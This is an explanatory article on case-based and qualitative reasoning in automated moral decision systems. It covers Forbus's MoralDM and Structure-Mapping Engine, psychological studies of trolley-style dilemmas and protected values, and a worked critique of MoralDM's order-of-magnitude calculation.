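# Analogical and qualitative reasoning in automated ethical decision systems

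## Deciding an ethical question by comparing it with earlier cases

In computer science, analogical reasoning about ethics means judging a new situation by its similarity to situations that someone has already judged. Qualitative reasoning means working with signs, orderings and rough sizes instead of exact numbers. A few programs combine the two. The best known come from Kenneth Forbus and the Qualitative Reasoning Group at Northwestern University. The group presented MoralDM in 2008 and has extended the work since, most recently with a formal theory of norms in 2025.

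A program that decides by comparing cases has to distinguish dilemmas that look alike but that people judge differently. In one pair of dilemmas, a bomb in a restaurant threatens to kill nine guests. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest. The setting is the same, and in both versions one guest would die instead of nine, but people generally accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the guest.

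The pair of dilemmas is one of four that Waldmann and Dieterich built in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (2007). Forbus's group later used all eight dilemmas as test material.

| Threat | Acting on the source of harm | Acting on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb will kill 9 restaurant guests | Throw the bomb onto the patio, killing 1 | Throw 1 guest onto the bomb |
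| A train will hit a bus with 10 passengers | Switch the train to a side track, where it hits a bus with 2 | Push a bus with 2 passengers into the train's path, in place of the first bus |
| A virus will paralyze 4 patients | Divert it through the ventilation into a room with 1 patient | Take bone marrow from 1 patient, who becomes paralyzed |
| A torpedo will hit a boat with 6 soldiers | Destroy the torpedo, which sinks a nearby submarine with 3 | Order 3 soldiers to steer their boat into its path |

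Fifty-six German students rated whether the person in each story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four settings, those who read about acting on the source of harm tended to recommend it, while those who read about acting on the victim tended to advise against it. The gap was about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. These are average ratings, so they do not show what share of people took each side.

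No student saw both versions in a pair, because people in pilot work who read both noticed how alike the versions were and carried their verdict over from one to the other. So people do reason from one case to a similar one, and in the pilot this erased the distinction the experiment was meant to measure.

### Rules, training and comparison

One way to build a system that agrees with most people on both bomb cases is to write rules, but simple rules fail. Bartels (2008) pointed out that in two trolley dilemmas with the same pattern, a broad ban on intentional killing might reject both actions, while counting lives would accept both. Philosophers have proposed finer rules that can separate the cases, but someone has to keep refining the rules as new cases turn up, and rules can conflict. Blass and Forbus (2015) observe in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* that people still make consistent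 moral decisions when their rules contradict each other.

Another way is to train the system on many human judgments. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, describe several examples. In one, researchers used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose between outcomes of driverless-car accidents. They modeled each voter's preferences, then merged these models into one that could settle new dilemmas by a kind of vote. Today's language models also fit this category, since whatever moral judgment they have comes from training. Nobody has to write the rules, but the method needs a great many judgments. For systems that learn to label actions right or wrong, Yu and colleagues think the main difficulty is describing dilemmas in a way that carries over from one kind to another.

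Forbus's group had the program compare new situations with ones already decided. Its case library stores descriptions of situations with their verdicts. Given a new situation (the target), the program looks for a similar stored one (the base) and applies its verdict to the target. A handful of decided cases may be enough, and a person can look up which precedent produced the answer.

The bomb pair shows how surface similarity can lead this method to the wrong precedent. Suppose the library contains the patio case and the new case is about throwing a guest. The two cases share the same restaurant, bomb and nine guests, but the patio case's verdict is the wrong one to copy. The bone marrow case is a better precedent, even though it has no bomb. The comparison therefore has to depend more on who does what to whom, and with what result, than on the setting and objects. The Structure-Mapping Engine,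 the program that compares cases in Forbus's systems, was designed around that idea.

Surveys usually divide the field differently. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 48 ethical machines and uses an older division into top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory, bottom-up systems, which learn, and hybrids. Case comparison fits this scheme awkwardly. Its verdicts come from examples, but someone must first decide which facts a description will record, and that choice can involve a good deal of theory.

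Moral theologians reasoned from decided cases long before computers existed. They called the method casuistry, a word that later became an insult for clever but unsound argument. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen set out a modern version for hospitals in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. The casuist starts from a paradigm case, on which nearly everyone agrees, and orders other cases by how far they differ from it. For example, the paradigm might be a competent adult who refuses an operation. A patient who refuses while feverish would be close to it, and a parent who refuses on behalf of a child would be further away. The similarities and differences between a new case and the paradigm guide the verdict, along with the maxims that bear on the circumstances. The ordering can also change, because unprecedented circumstances may turn a marginal case into a paradigm. Forbus's programs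 also reason outward from settled cases, but they lack the casuist's trained sense of which circumstances matter, so the case descriptions have to indicate this.

Qualitative reasoning helps a program compare cases whose numbers differ. An engineer can predict that a bathtub will fill if more water runs in than drains out, without knowing either rate. Much of Forbus's field consists of getting programs to draw such conclusions. The table above compares one death with nine, two victims with ten, one with four and three with six. No two rows have the same numbers, but all four can be described qualitatively as cases where fewer people suffer if someone acts, which lets a program match them. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) also uses rough sizes to represent the difference between values that people will trade and values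 that they will not.

### What psychologists have found

A protected value, also called a sacred value, is a value that people refuse to trade off against others, however large the gain. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values come from absolute rules about actions, such as "do not kill", rather than from placing a very high value on outcomes. If so, people who hold them should care less about quantities, because killing one person breaks the rule just as killing ten does.

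Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron devised a way to measure this. In one of their scenarios, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, and then give the largest number of extinctions they would accept for doing so. Their score is that number divided by 20, so someone who would accept up to 15 extinctions scores 0.75, and someone who would not cause even one scores 0. People with a protected value for the species tend to score lower.

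This result depends on how the question is asked. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (2007), Bartels and Medin gave 74 students three of these scenarios. Half answered in the original format, and the other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would open the dam if it killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. In the original format, students who held more of the relevant protected values were less sensitive to quantity (a correlation of −0.57). With the series of questions, they were more sensitive (0.38). Bartels and Medin suspect that the first format draws attention to whether one should act at all, while the second takes a trade for granted and draws attention to its terms. They compare this to selling an heirloom. An owner may be reluctant to sell at any price but, having decided to sell, may insist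 on the best price out of respect for the thing. A program built on the rule that protected values make people less sensitive to quantity therefore models only the responses to the original format.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) is the classic demonstration. In one scenario, John, a club tennis player, is due to face Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John, who could have warned him, says nothing. John's intention and Ivan's stomach ache are the same in both endings. Across the paper's scenarios, participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, and many also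 thought that omissions do not cause outcomes.

The evidence still supports the effect, with some caveats. Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that null results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions.

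Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that protected values and omission bias go together, as one would expect if protected values are bans on certain acts. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, used environmental scenarios and found that people with protected values felt obliged to step in and leaned toward action. The link seems to depend on whether the value forbids doing something or letting it happen.

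A protected value against killing and a bias against harmful action both count against throwing the guest, but they count equally against throwing the bomb. The exception in the restaurant case therefore needs another explanation.

Blass and Forbus use the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense. Under this principle, harm can be permissible as a side effect of preventing greater harm, but not as a means of preventing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions: the act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the bad. A quick test for the third condition is to imagine the victim absent. Throwing the bomb onto the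 patio would still save the nine if nobody were there, whereas the nine would die if there were no guest to throw.

Waldmann and Dieterich had a different explanation, and they ran a second experiment to separate the two. They took the train dilemma and bent the side track so that it looped back to the main line. Now the train would return and hit the ten passengers unless the bus with two stood in its way. The two have become a means, so double effect should forbid throwing the switch. On the six-point scale, students gave the ordinary side track an average of 4.85 and the loop 4.74, which is no real difference. Pushing the bus with two people into the train's path got 3.73. (Even that is slightly above the midpoint, so these students were readier to act than those in the first experiment.)

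This evidence suggests that people's judgments depend on where one intervenes. People who consider redirecting a train compare where it would go with where it would otherwise have gone, so they think about both groups of victims. When they consider moving a bus, they compare what would happen to its passengers with and without the move, and pay less attention to the ten people on the track. Waldmann and Dieterich call this intervention myopia. The evidence is mixed, since Marc Hauser and colleagues found that a scenario with a looped track got intermediate ratings. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this to the study's wording, which described the man on the loop as a "heavy object".

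The two explanations agree on all eight dilemmas in the table. Every case of acting on the victim is also a case of using someone as a means. A program can therefore match people's judgments on all eight without showing which explanation is true. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that double effect has critics but keep it as the simplest account of the results they simulate.

The label "means" may also depend on a moral judgment. Suppose someone diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people would say this person killed the workman intentionally, though they call the same death a side effect when the diversion saves five lives. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that disapproval makes people more likely to call a result intentional. If the person who describes a case for the program has already judged it, the description may reflect that judgment.

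### Predicting judgments and judging correctly

All of these findings concern what people think, not whether they are right, and work on moral machines easily confuses the two. Waldmann and Dieterich distinguish them, saying that psychology has mainly descriptive goals and that a complete normative account is a task for philosophers.

MoralDM's stated aim is descriptive. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, scored it by whether its choices matched those of participants in published experiments. Blass and Forbus likewise count the majority's choice as correct, because they hold that solutions to moral dilemmas depend on the norms of whoever is deciding. But they also write of systems that people could trust to make the right decision in high-stakes settings such as highway driving. Agreement with experimental participants is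 evidence that a system models human moral judgment, but it is evidence that the system makes the right decisions only if those participants judged well.

Spranca and colleagues call omission bias a bias because they hold that, when intention, knowledge and outcome are equal, the difference between acting and not acting has no moral weight. On that view, a program that reproduces the bias perfectly has learned a mistake. Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm, think the difference does matter, in which case the program may not have learned a mistake. Data on what people say can't settle this disagreement. Experts also change their minds, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did. Her articles made the trolley switch famous, but in 2008 she reversed her view and argued that a bystander should not throw it.

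The distinction matters in practice once a verdict becomes a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers a driverless car whose designers treat the popular answer to the trolley problem as a reason to swerve onto a sidewalk. The bystander at the switch has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, but a car may well have duties to its passengers, and the people on the sidewalk may not have accepted the risks that drivers take on. A library of trolley verdicts includes such duties only if someone recorded them.

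## Structural analogy and how a program compares two cases

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is based on a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that counting shared features cannot explain analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Batteries and reservoirs also tend to be cylindrical, but this does not strengthen the analogy. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4 because the second number is twice the first in both pairs, regardless of what else 3 and 2 have in common.

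Gentner's theory treats a description as a set of entities and a set of statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one entity, such as YELLOW(sun), where YELLOW is the predicate and sun is its argument. A first-order relation connects two or more entities, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects other statements. For example, CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)] means that the sun's pull makes the planet orbit it.

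When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they carry over relations but not attributes, so they conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over only some of the relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another (if a planet outweighed the sun, the sun would orbit the planet), but temperature is not part of that system.

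Gentner considered giving causal knowledge special priority but thought this would limit the scope of analogy unreasonably. Morally important facts get no special priority either, so the weight given to the fact that someone was killed depends only on how it connects to the rest of the description.

The theory also distinguishes kinds of likeness. Two situations are literally similar if both their attributes and their relations match, and analogous if mainly the relations do. If only the attributes match, Gentner calls the likeness a mere appearance match. The two restaurant dilemmas are close to literal similarity, while throwing a guest onto a bomb and taking a patient's bone marrow are analogous.

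### Aligning the two bomb cases

A reader can follow SME by hand using a simplified encoding of the restaurant dilemmas. The base is the patio case, whose verdict is already decided, and the target is the guest case. "One" stands for the guest who would die if someone acts, and "nine" for the guests the bomb threatens.

| Meaning | Patio case (base) | Guest case (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone performs an act | DOES(actor, act) | DOES(actor, act) |
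| The act moves something | ACTS-ON(act, bomb) | ACTS-ON(act, one) |
| The act leads to harm to one guest | CAUSES(act, HARMED(one)) | CAUSES(act, HARMED(one)) |
| The act prevents harm to nine guests | PREVENTS(act, HARMED(nine)) | PREVENTS(act, HARMED(nine)) |
| The bomb endangers nine guests | THREATENS(bomb, nine) | THREATENS(bomb, nine) |
| Verdict | ACCEPTABLE(act) | Undecided |

Real descriptions are longer. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 16 entities and 31 relations per case across 41 moral cases.

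SME first proposes local matches by pairing each statement in the base with every statement in the target that has the same predicate, and then pairing their arguments. It ignores contradictions at this stage. For example, it pairs the two ACTS-ON statements, and therefore the bomb in the patio case with the guest in the other case. It also pairs HARMED(one) with HARMED(nine).

Next, SME applies two constraints. If two statements match, their arguments must match too, and each item in one case can match at most one item in the other. The second constraint reveals the difference between the dilemmas. To match the ACTS-ON statements, SME has to match the bomb with the one guest. But it has to match the bomb with the bomb for the THREATENS statements, and the guest with the guest for the CAUSES statements, so no single mapping can include all three pairs of statements.

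SME then scores the local matches. *Supplemental Material*, by Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, gives the default settings. A match between identical predicates or between entities starts with 0.0005, counted here as 1 point because only relative sizes matter. Each match then passes eight times its own score down to the matches between its arguments. A match between top-level statements therefore has 1 point, a match between statements inside them has 1 + 8 × 1 = 9, and a match between entities inside those has 1 + 8 × 9 = 73. SME implements systematicity in this way, by giving more points to matches that sit beneath a deep structure.

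Finally, SME builds a mapping from pieces, each made up of a top-level match and everything beneath it. It starts with the highest-scoring piece and repeatedly adds the next best one that is consistent with those already chosen, until nothing more fits. Here it starts with the PREVENTS match (116 points), then adds CAUSES (108), THREATENS (91) and DOES (35). The ACTS-ON match also has 35 points, but SME leaves it out because it conflicts with the pieces already chosen.

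The mapping's score is the sum of its matches, counting each once. The table below compares this score with the one the guest case gets when matched with itself. The table counts only statements and entities to keep the arithmetic short.

| Matched items | Patio case with guest case | Guest case with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level statements | 4 | 5 |
| The two HARMED statements | 18 | 18 |
| Actor | 9 | 9 |
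| Act | 25 | 33 |
| One guest | 73 | 81 |
| Nine guests | 81 | 81 |
| Bomb | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 219 | 236 |

Long descriptions can score higher than short ones, so a raw score is a poor measure of how similar two cases are. One way to correct for this is to normalize the score by dividing it by the score of the target matched with itself, which here gives 219/236, or 0.93 out of a possible 1. Dehghani and colleagues say only that MoralDM normalizes the score against the size of the scenario.

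The mapping also produces candidate inferences. SME copies to the target any top-level statement in the base that is unmatched but mentions something matched. In this example it copies two. One is that the act moves the bomb, which is false in the guest case. The other is ACCEPTABLE(act), the verdict that most people reject.

If a copied statement mentions an entity with no counterpart, SME creates a placeholder for it. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME compares a pendulum with a steel spring and block and infers that the Earth is made of "something like" steel. SME cannot detect that this is implausible, because it estimates only how well the mapping supports an inference. Other parts of the system must check whether the inference is true.

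### The relation that separates the cases

The cases match so well because they differ only in what the act moves. The unmatched ACTS-ON statement lowers the score by only 17 points, 1 for itself and 8 for each of its two arguments, but that may still be enough for SME to find a better precedent. The bone marrow case has the same five statements as the guest case, with a virus in place of the bomb, four patients in place of nine guests, and an act directed at the one patient. It scores 236 out of 236, or 1.00, so the program would copy its verdict instead.

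That advantage is fragile, because SME also matches attributes. Suppose both restaurant cases record that the threat is a bomb and that the person harmed is a restaurant guest. Each shared attribute adds 9 points, 1 for the statement and 8 for its entity. The patio case now scores 237 out of a possible 254, and the bone marrow case still scores 236. Two details of the setting have outweighed the one morally relevant relation. Forbus and colleagues expect relations to prevail over shallower matches most of the time, but ACTS-ON is an isolated first-order relation, and systematicity gives such relations little weight.

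Adding a higher-order relation changes the result. Suppose the guest case and the bone marrow case also contain MEANS(one, PREVENTS(act, HARMED(nine))), with four patients replacing the nine guests in the bone marrow case. The relation means that the act prevents the greater harm by means of the one person. The patio case has no such relation because the death there is only a side effect. Since the new statement is deeply nested and points multiply as they pass down through the levels, the score for matching the guest case with itself rises from 254 to 911.

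| Information in the descriptions | Score of patio case | Score of bone marrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Five statements | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Also two details of the setting | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Also who serves as a means | 0.26 | 0.98 |

(In the second row, the patio case is ahead by a single point before rounding.)

Whoever described the cases drew the distinction about using someone as a means, and SME's comparison then made it affect the result. SME did not derive the claim that using someone as a means is wrong. Because researchers can choose such statements to get the answer they want, Forbus's group tries to generate descriptions automatically where it can.

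Another remedy is to store a reason with the verdict. If the patio case included the statement that the act is acceptable because it moves the bomb, SME would copy the whole statement to the guest case. Another part of the program could then detect that the act in the guest case doesn't move the bomb, and discard the inference. This also requires someone to supply the reason.

### How SME changed

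The first version of SME, from 1986, had separate rules for analogy, literal similarity and surface resemblance, so someone had to decide in advance which kind of match to look for. The version that Forbus and colleagues published in 2017 always looks for every kind of match and classifies the comparison by the result. This is more realistic, since people can notice a likeness they weren't expecting. It is also why details of the setting count in the bomb example.

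The original program also built every possible mapping, which quickly becomes impractical as descriptions grow. SME now merges the best pieces first, as in the worked example, and keeps at most three mappings. This shortcut can miss the best mapping, but in an early test it found the same one as the exhaustive search for 52 of 56 analogies. The running time now grows at worst slightly faster than the square of the size of the descriptions.

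Other additions help with large tasks. SME can extend a mapping as new facts arrive, or restart the merging if the early facts were misleading. Researchers can declare some predicates, such as "and", too common to justify a match by themselves. This made no difference to the moral cases, where "and" rarely appeared. A larger system can require or forbid particular matches. For example, a tutoring program that compares electricity with water can require current to correspond to flow.

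Candidate inferences now get two scores. Support measures how much of the mapping supports an inference, and extrapolation measures how far the inference goes beyond the mapping. Forbus and colleagues suggest that high extrapolation is useful in brainstorming, while low extrapolation may be better for comparing familiar situations of the same kind.

The central constraints have stayed the same. Gentner and Forbus (2025) still start their review from one-to-one correspondence and matching arguments, and propose these psychological models as a new technology for AI.

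### Whether people compare moral cases this way

SME has some support as a model of how people compare things in general. People are quicker to say that two things are different when the things are very dissimilar, but quicker to name a difference when the things are very similar. SME predicts both results because dissimilar things produce few local matches, so the comparison can stop early, whereas naming a difference usually requires a finished alignment, and similar things align faster. Forbus and colleagues know of no other model that predicts this pattern, which Sagi, Gentner and Lovett confirmed in 2012.

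Morteza Dehghani, Gentner, Forbus and colleagues tested whether people also use such comparisons in moral decisions. Their first account, *Analogy and moral decision making* (2009), covers two experiments. Dehghani's dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), gives the fullest account, with three experiments.

The experiments relied on stories that Iranians already knew. In an online pilot, 199 Iranians listed moral and cultural stories, and Dehghani chose three about sacrifice:

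- The champion wrestler Pourya Vali overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money and buy a house. He loses on purpose.
- During the Iran–Iraq War, a boy named Hossein Fahmideh stops a column of tanks by blowing himself up under one of them.
- A farmer finds that a landslide has blocked a railway. He sets his coat on fire and stands in front of an oncoming train to warn the driver.

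Instead of these originals, participants read altered versions that stopped before the decision, and said what the hero should do. They then said whether the story reminded them of another one, and listed the similarities and differences.

For the wrestling story, the surface version replaced wrestling with ping pong, and the son needed the prize money to get married. The structural version kept the wrestling but had the mother want expensive clothes. A third version changed both. A fourth changed the story's central value by making the hero the lesser-known wrestler, so losing would help the champion keep his status. In the structural version of the war story, the boy could warn his commander in time for other units to attack the tanks. In the structural version of the railway story, the stationmaster could reroute the train, and standing on the tracks might bring the farmer fame and a cash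 prize.

The participants were 364 Iranian students and 48 Northwestern undergraduates. The Northwestern students read English versions and didn't know the originals. If the Iranians were reasoning from the originals, they should have chosen sacrifice more often when only the surface details had changed. The table shows the percentage who chose sacrifice, with the figures for Americans in parentheses.

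| Version | Wrestler | Boy soldier | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changed | 83 (7) | 50 (33) | 83 (46) |
| Structure changed | 65 (0) | 32 (17) | 56 (37) |
| Both changed | 82 (0) | 45 (25) | 47 (48) |
| Central value changed | 68 (0) | 30 (22) | Not used |

In all three stories, Iranians chose sacrifice significantly more often when the surface changed than when the structure changed. The Americans' choices did not differ significantly between versions.

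The versions that changed both surface and structure did not fit the prediction in the first two stories, where people chose sacrifice almost as often as in the versions that changed only the surface. Dehghani suspects that they reminded people of other Iranian stories that praise sacrifice. The farmer's story has a single standard form, which Iranian children read in third grade, and its results matched the prediction.

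A more serious difficulty is that the structural changes also gave people new reasons for their choices. Someone who had never heard of Pourya Vali might well lose a match to help a family buy a house, but not to help a mother buy expensive clothes. The Americans should have revealed such an effect, but almost none of them would lose the match in any version, so their figure had no room to fall. In the boy soldier's story, the American figure fell from 33% to 17%, nearly as large a drop in percentage points as the Iranians', but it was not significant with only about a dozen Americans per version. Dehghani calculated that even a much larger American group would have been unlikely to show all the differences found among the Iranians, but it might still have shown the one between surface and structural changes.

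Dehghani's figures also allow a comparison between Iranians who recalled the original story and those who didn't. In the surface version of the wrestling story, about 83% of those who recalled the original chose sacrifice, as did about 82% of the rest. The figures were about 64% and 66% in the structural version, and 82% for both groups in the version with both changes. Only the version with a different central value showed a clear gap, 77% against 61%. If recalling the story drives the choice, the gaps should be larger.

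People may draw on a story without being able to name it, and some of the others had similar stories in mind. The farmer's story fits the theory better. In the surface version, about 88% of those who recalled the original chose sacrifice, compared with about half of those who didn't, though the second figure is uncertain because few people failed to recall it. The experiments show that Iranians judged these dilemmas differently from Americans, and that the changes in structure affected their choices. The evidence that they chose by aligning the dilemma with a remembered story is weaker.

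Dehghani also gave the three originals to MoralDM and had it decide the altered versions. All of them, including those with a changed structure, passed the program's threshold for similarity to their originals, so the score alone didn't separate them, as with the five-statement encoding of the bomb cases. MoralDM needed a further check that compared the moral value of the hero's intention in the two stories. Risking one's life to save bus passengers passed this check, but risking it for fame and money did not.

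When the check failed, MoralDM used rules that selected whatever benefited the hero. Its decisions reproduce the direction of the Iranian results but not always the majority choice. In the structural versions, 65% of Iranians still chose to lose the wrestling match and 56% still chose to stand in front of the train, whereas MoralDM selected the self-interested option in both.

### Coherence among rights and duties

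Among the Iranian participants, 92% of those who listed structural similarities between the wrestling dilemma and the original story had chosen sacrifice, while 71% of those who listed structural differences had chosen to win. Dehghani takes this as evidence that the comparison guided the choice. But participants listed similarities after choosing, so they may have looked for ones that supported their decision.

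Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell's account of moral judgment would predict this. In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), they argue that people reach moral judgments by looking for a set of beliefs that fit together. These include beliefs about rights, duties, facts, motives and consequences, some of which support one another and some of which conflict. The beliefs shape the verdict, but as it emerges, people also strengthen the beliefs that fit it and weaken those that don't.

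An earlier experiment by Holyoak and Dan Simon, from 1999, found this for analogies in particular. Participants judged a lawsuit over a damaging message that an investor had posted on an electronic bulletin board. One disputed point was whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Participants rated this and other points separately before they saw the case, and again after deciding it. Their second ratings had moved toward whatever supported their verdict. For example, those who ruled against the investor came to find the newspaper comparison more convincing.

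SME aligns two fixed descriptions and proposes inferences, and the verdict never alters the descriptions or the match. Holyoak has long favored a different approach. In ACME, a program he and Paul Thagard published in 1989, the goals of a comparison influence the mapping from the start. Forbus and colleagues object that ACME could match several items to one, produced only one interpretation, and could not draw new inferences unless someone suggested them. These are good reasons to prefer SME for finding correspondences, but they have no bearing on whether people adjust their moral beliefs to fit a verdict.

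Both accounts could be partly right. A remembered case could be among the things people try to fit with their other beliefs, and structure mapping could explain how they align it with the new case. Either account could explain why the participants in Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot carried their verdict from one version of a dilemma to the other. They may have copied the first verdict by analogy, or they may have wanted their two answers to be consistent.

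To distinguish the accounts, researchers could ask one group to rate how similar a dilemma is to a familiar story without deciding the dilemma. A second group would decide first and then rate the similarity. Structure mapping by itself gives no reason for the ratings to differ. If Holyoak and Powell are right, the second group should rate the story as more similar when it supports their decision and less similar when it does not.

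## Orders of magnitude and values that people refuse to trade

SME can align two dilemmas, but it does not determine whether saving 1,000 people is a large or small gain if 100 others die. MoralDM handles amounts separately, using a method that engineers developed for problems where some quantities are too small to matter. The method classifies pairs of quantities by rough relations, such as "close to" and "distant from". Dehghani and colleagues chose it to model the finding that people with protected values pay less attention to quantities.

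### Reasoning with rough sizes

Raiman published FOG, the first formal system of this kind, in 1986. In FOG, one quantity could be negligible compared with another, close to it, or comparable to it, and 32 rules governed what a program could infer from these three relations. A circuit-diagnosis program called DEDALE used FOG to reason about currents that nobody could observe directly.

Dague (1993) describes several limitations of FOG in *Numeric Reasoning with Relative Orders of Magnitude*. Its categories didn't overlap, so a quantity that grew steadily would jump from one to the next. It had no good way to take in numbers. Its conclusions could also be false of real quantities. For example, if "close" means within 10%, then 100 is close to 90, and 90 is close to 81. A system that treats closeness as transitive will conclude that 100 is close to 81, although they differ by 19%.

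A successor called O(M) allowed its relations to be interpreted strictly or heuristically. Mavrovouniotis and Stephanopoulos wrote in *Reasoning with Orders of Magnitude and Approximate Relations* that the strict interpretation allows exact inferences, while the heuristic one allows bolder, more human-like inferences that may be wrong. Dague objected that the heuristic interpretation guarantees a correct result only for a single step, not for a chain of steps.

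Dague's own solution came in two stages. The first, ROM(K), added the relation "distant from". Two quantities are distant if the difference between them is comparable to one of them. A pair can now be both comparable and distant, which allows a gradual change from one relation to the next. But ROM(K) still infers that if X is negligible compared with Y, and Z is comparable to X, then Z is also negligible compared with Y. Dague applied ROM(K) to a heat exchanger, counting a quantity as negligible if it was at most 10% of another, and as comparable if it was within a factor of five. With these thresholds, Z could be five times X, and therefore as much as half of Y. Four of the five conclusions about the heat exchanger were too strong.

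The second stage, ROM(R), applies the rules to real numbers and tracks the precision lost at each step. From the two 10% matches above, it derives only that 100 is within 19% of 81. In the heat exchanger, it derives that Z is at most half of Y. An engineer chooses two numbers, k₁ and k₂, to set how strict the relations are. With k₁ at 0.1 and k₂ at 0.2, 95 is close to 100, 5 is negligible compared with 100, and 50 is both comparable to 100 and distant from it.

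### The version in MoralDM

Some decision scientists proposed that people give protected values infinite utility. Dehghani follows Baron and Spranca in rejecting this, because such people would put all their effort and resources into those values and neglect everything else. An adjustable tolerance seemed more promising because sensitivity to quantity varies with culture and circumstances, and a program could represent this by making its comparisons more or less strict. Dehghani and colleagues chose ROM(R) because its results hold for real numbers and its relations change gradually.

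They then simplified it, replacing Dague's two numbers with a single number k between 0 and 1. For two quantities A and B, the definitions are:

- A is close to B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- B is greater than A if |A| ≤ k × |B|.
- A is distant from B if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).

When k is 0.5, for example, 60 is close to 100 because they differ by 40, which is below the tolerance of 50, while 40 is distant from 100 because they differ by 60. A higher k makes more pairs count as close, so the program is less sensitive to quantity.

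The simplification removes much of what distinguished ROM(R). "Close to" and "distant from" are now exact opposites, so a tiny change can turn one into the other. Dague had shown that using one number instead of two leads back to FOG and its abrupt jumps. "Greater than" is Dague's "negligible" relation renamed, so at k = 0.5 the program counts 100 as greater than 40 but not as greater than 60. MoralDM makes a single comparison, so a guarantee about chains of inference is of little use.

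MoralDM also calculates k from the two utilities it is comparing, a and b, as 1 − |a/b|. It then calculates an adjustment, ε, which is k/(1 − k) if k is below ½ and (1 − k)/k otherwise. It adds ε to k if the dilemma involves a protected value and subtracts ε if not. When a protected value is involved, the program's rules favor inaction unless the two utilities are distant, in which case the rules favor the option with the higher utility.

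### The food convoy

The papers illustrate this with a dilemma from Ritov and Baron. A convoy of trucks is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. According to Dehghani, 63% of participants would not redirect the convoy.

Dehghani and colleagues give this calculation:

1. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and loses 100, so its utility is 900. The utility of inaction is −900.
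2. The formula gives k = 0, with ε = 1.
3. Causing a death violates a protected value, so k becomes 0 + 1 = 1.
4. The two utilities are therefore close, and MoralDM selects inaction.
5. Without a protected value, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been distant.

This does not follow from the formulas. When k is 0, ε is 0/(1 − 0), which is 0, not 1, so the protected value would change nothing. Even if ε were 1, the utilities would not be close, because 900 and −900 differ by 1,800 and the tolerance at k = 1 is only 900. No permitted value of k would help, since a positive and a negative number always differ by more than the larger of their sizes. Dropping the minus sign doesn't help either, because 900 is close to 900 at every permitted k, with or without a protected value. Step 5 is also a problem, because the rule subtracts ε when there is no protected value, which would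 make k equal to −1 if ε were 1.

The same problem arises for any act that saves s people and loses l. The act's utility is s − l, and the utility of inaction is l − s. These are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so k and ε are always 0. The order-of-magnitude comparison therefore gives the same result for saving 1,000 people and losing 999 as for saving a million and losing one.

None of the group's other accounts corrects the calculation outright. *MoralDM*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, leaves out the formula for k and refers readers elsewhere. Its example is a road-safety program that could save 200 lives in a new area instead of 50 in the present one. The paper calls the utilities, 150 and −150, "almost equal". Dehghani's dissertation repeats the convoy calculation with k = 0 and ε = 1.

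The rules in the dissertation's appendix, however, calculate k from the number of people an act would kill and the number it would save, instead of from net utilities. For the convoy, these numbers are −100 and 1,000, so k is 0.9 and ε is about 0.11. If the final comparison ignores the minus sign, the difference between them is 900. The protected value raises the tolerance from 900 to 1,011, so the numbers count as close. Without a protected value, the tolerance falls to 789, so they count as distant. Both results match those in the main text.

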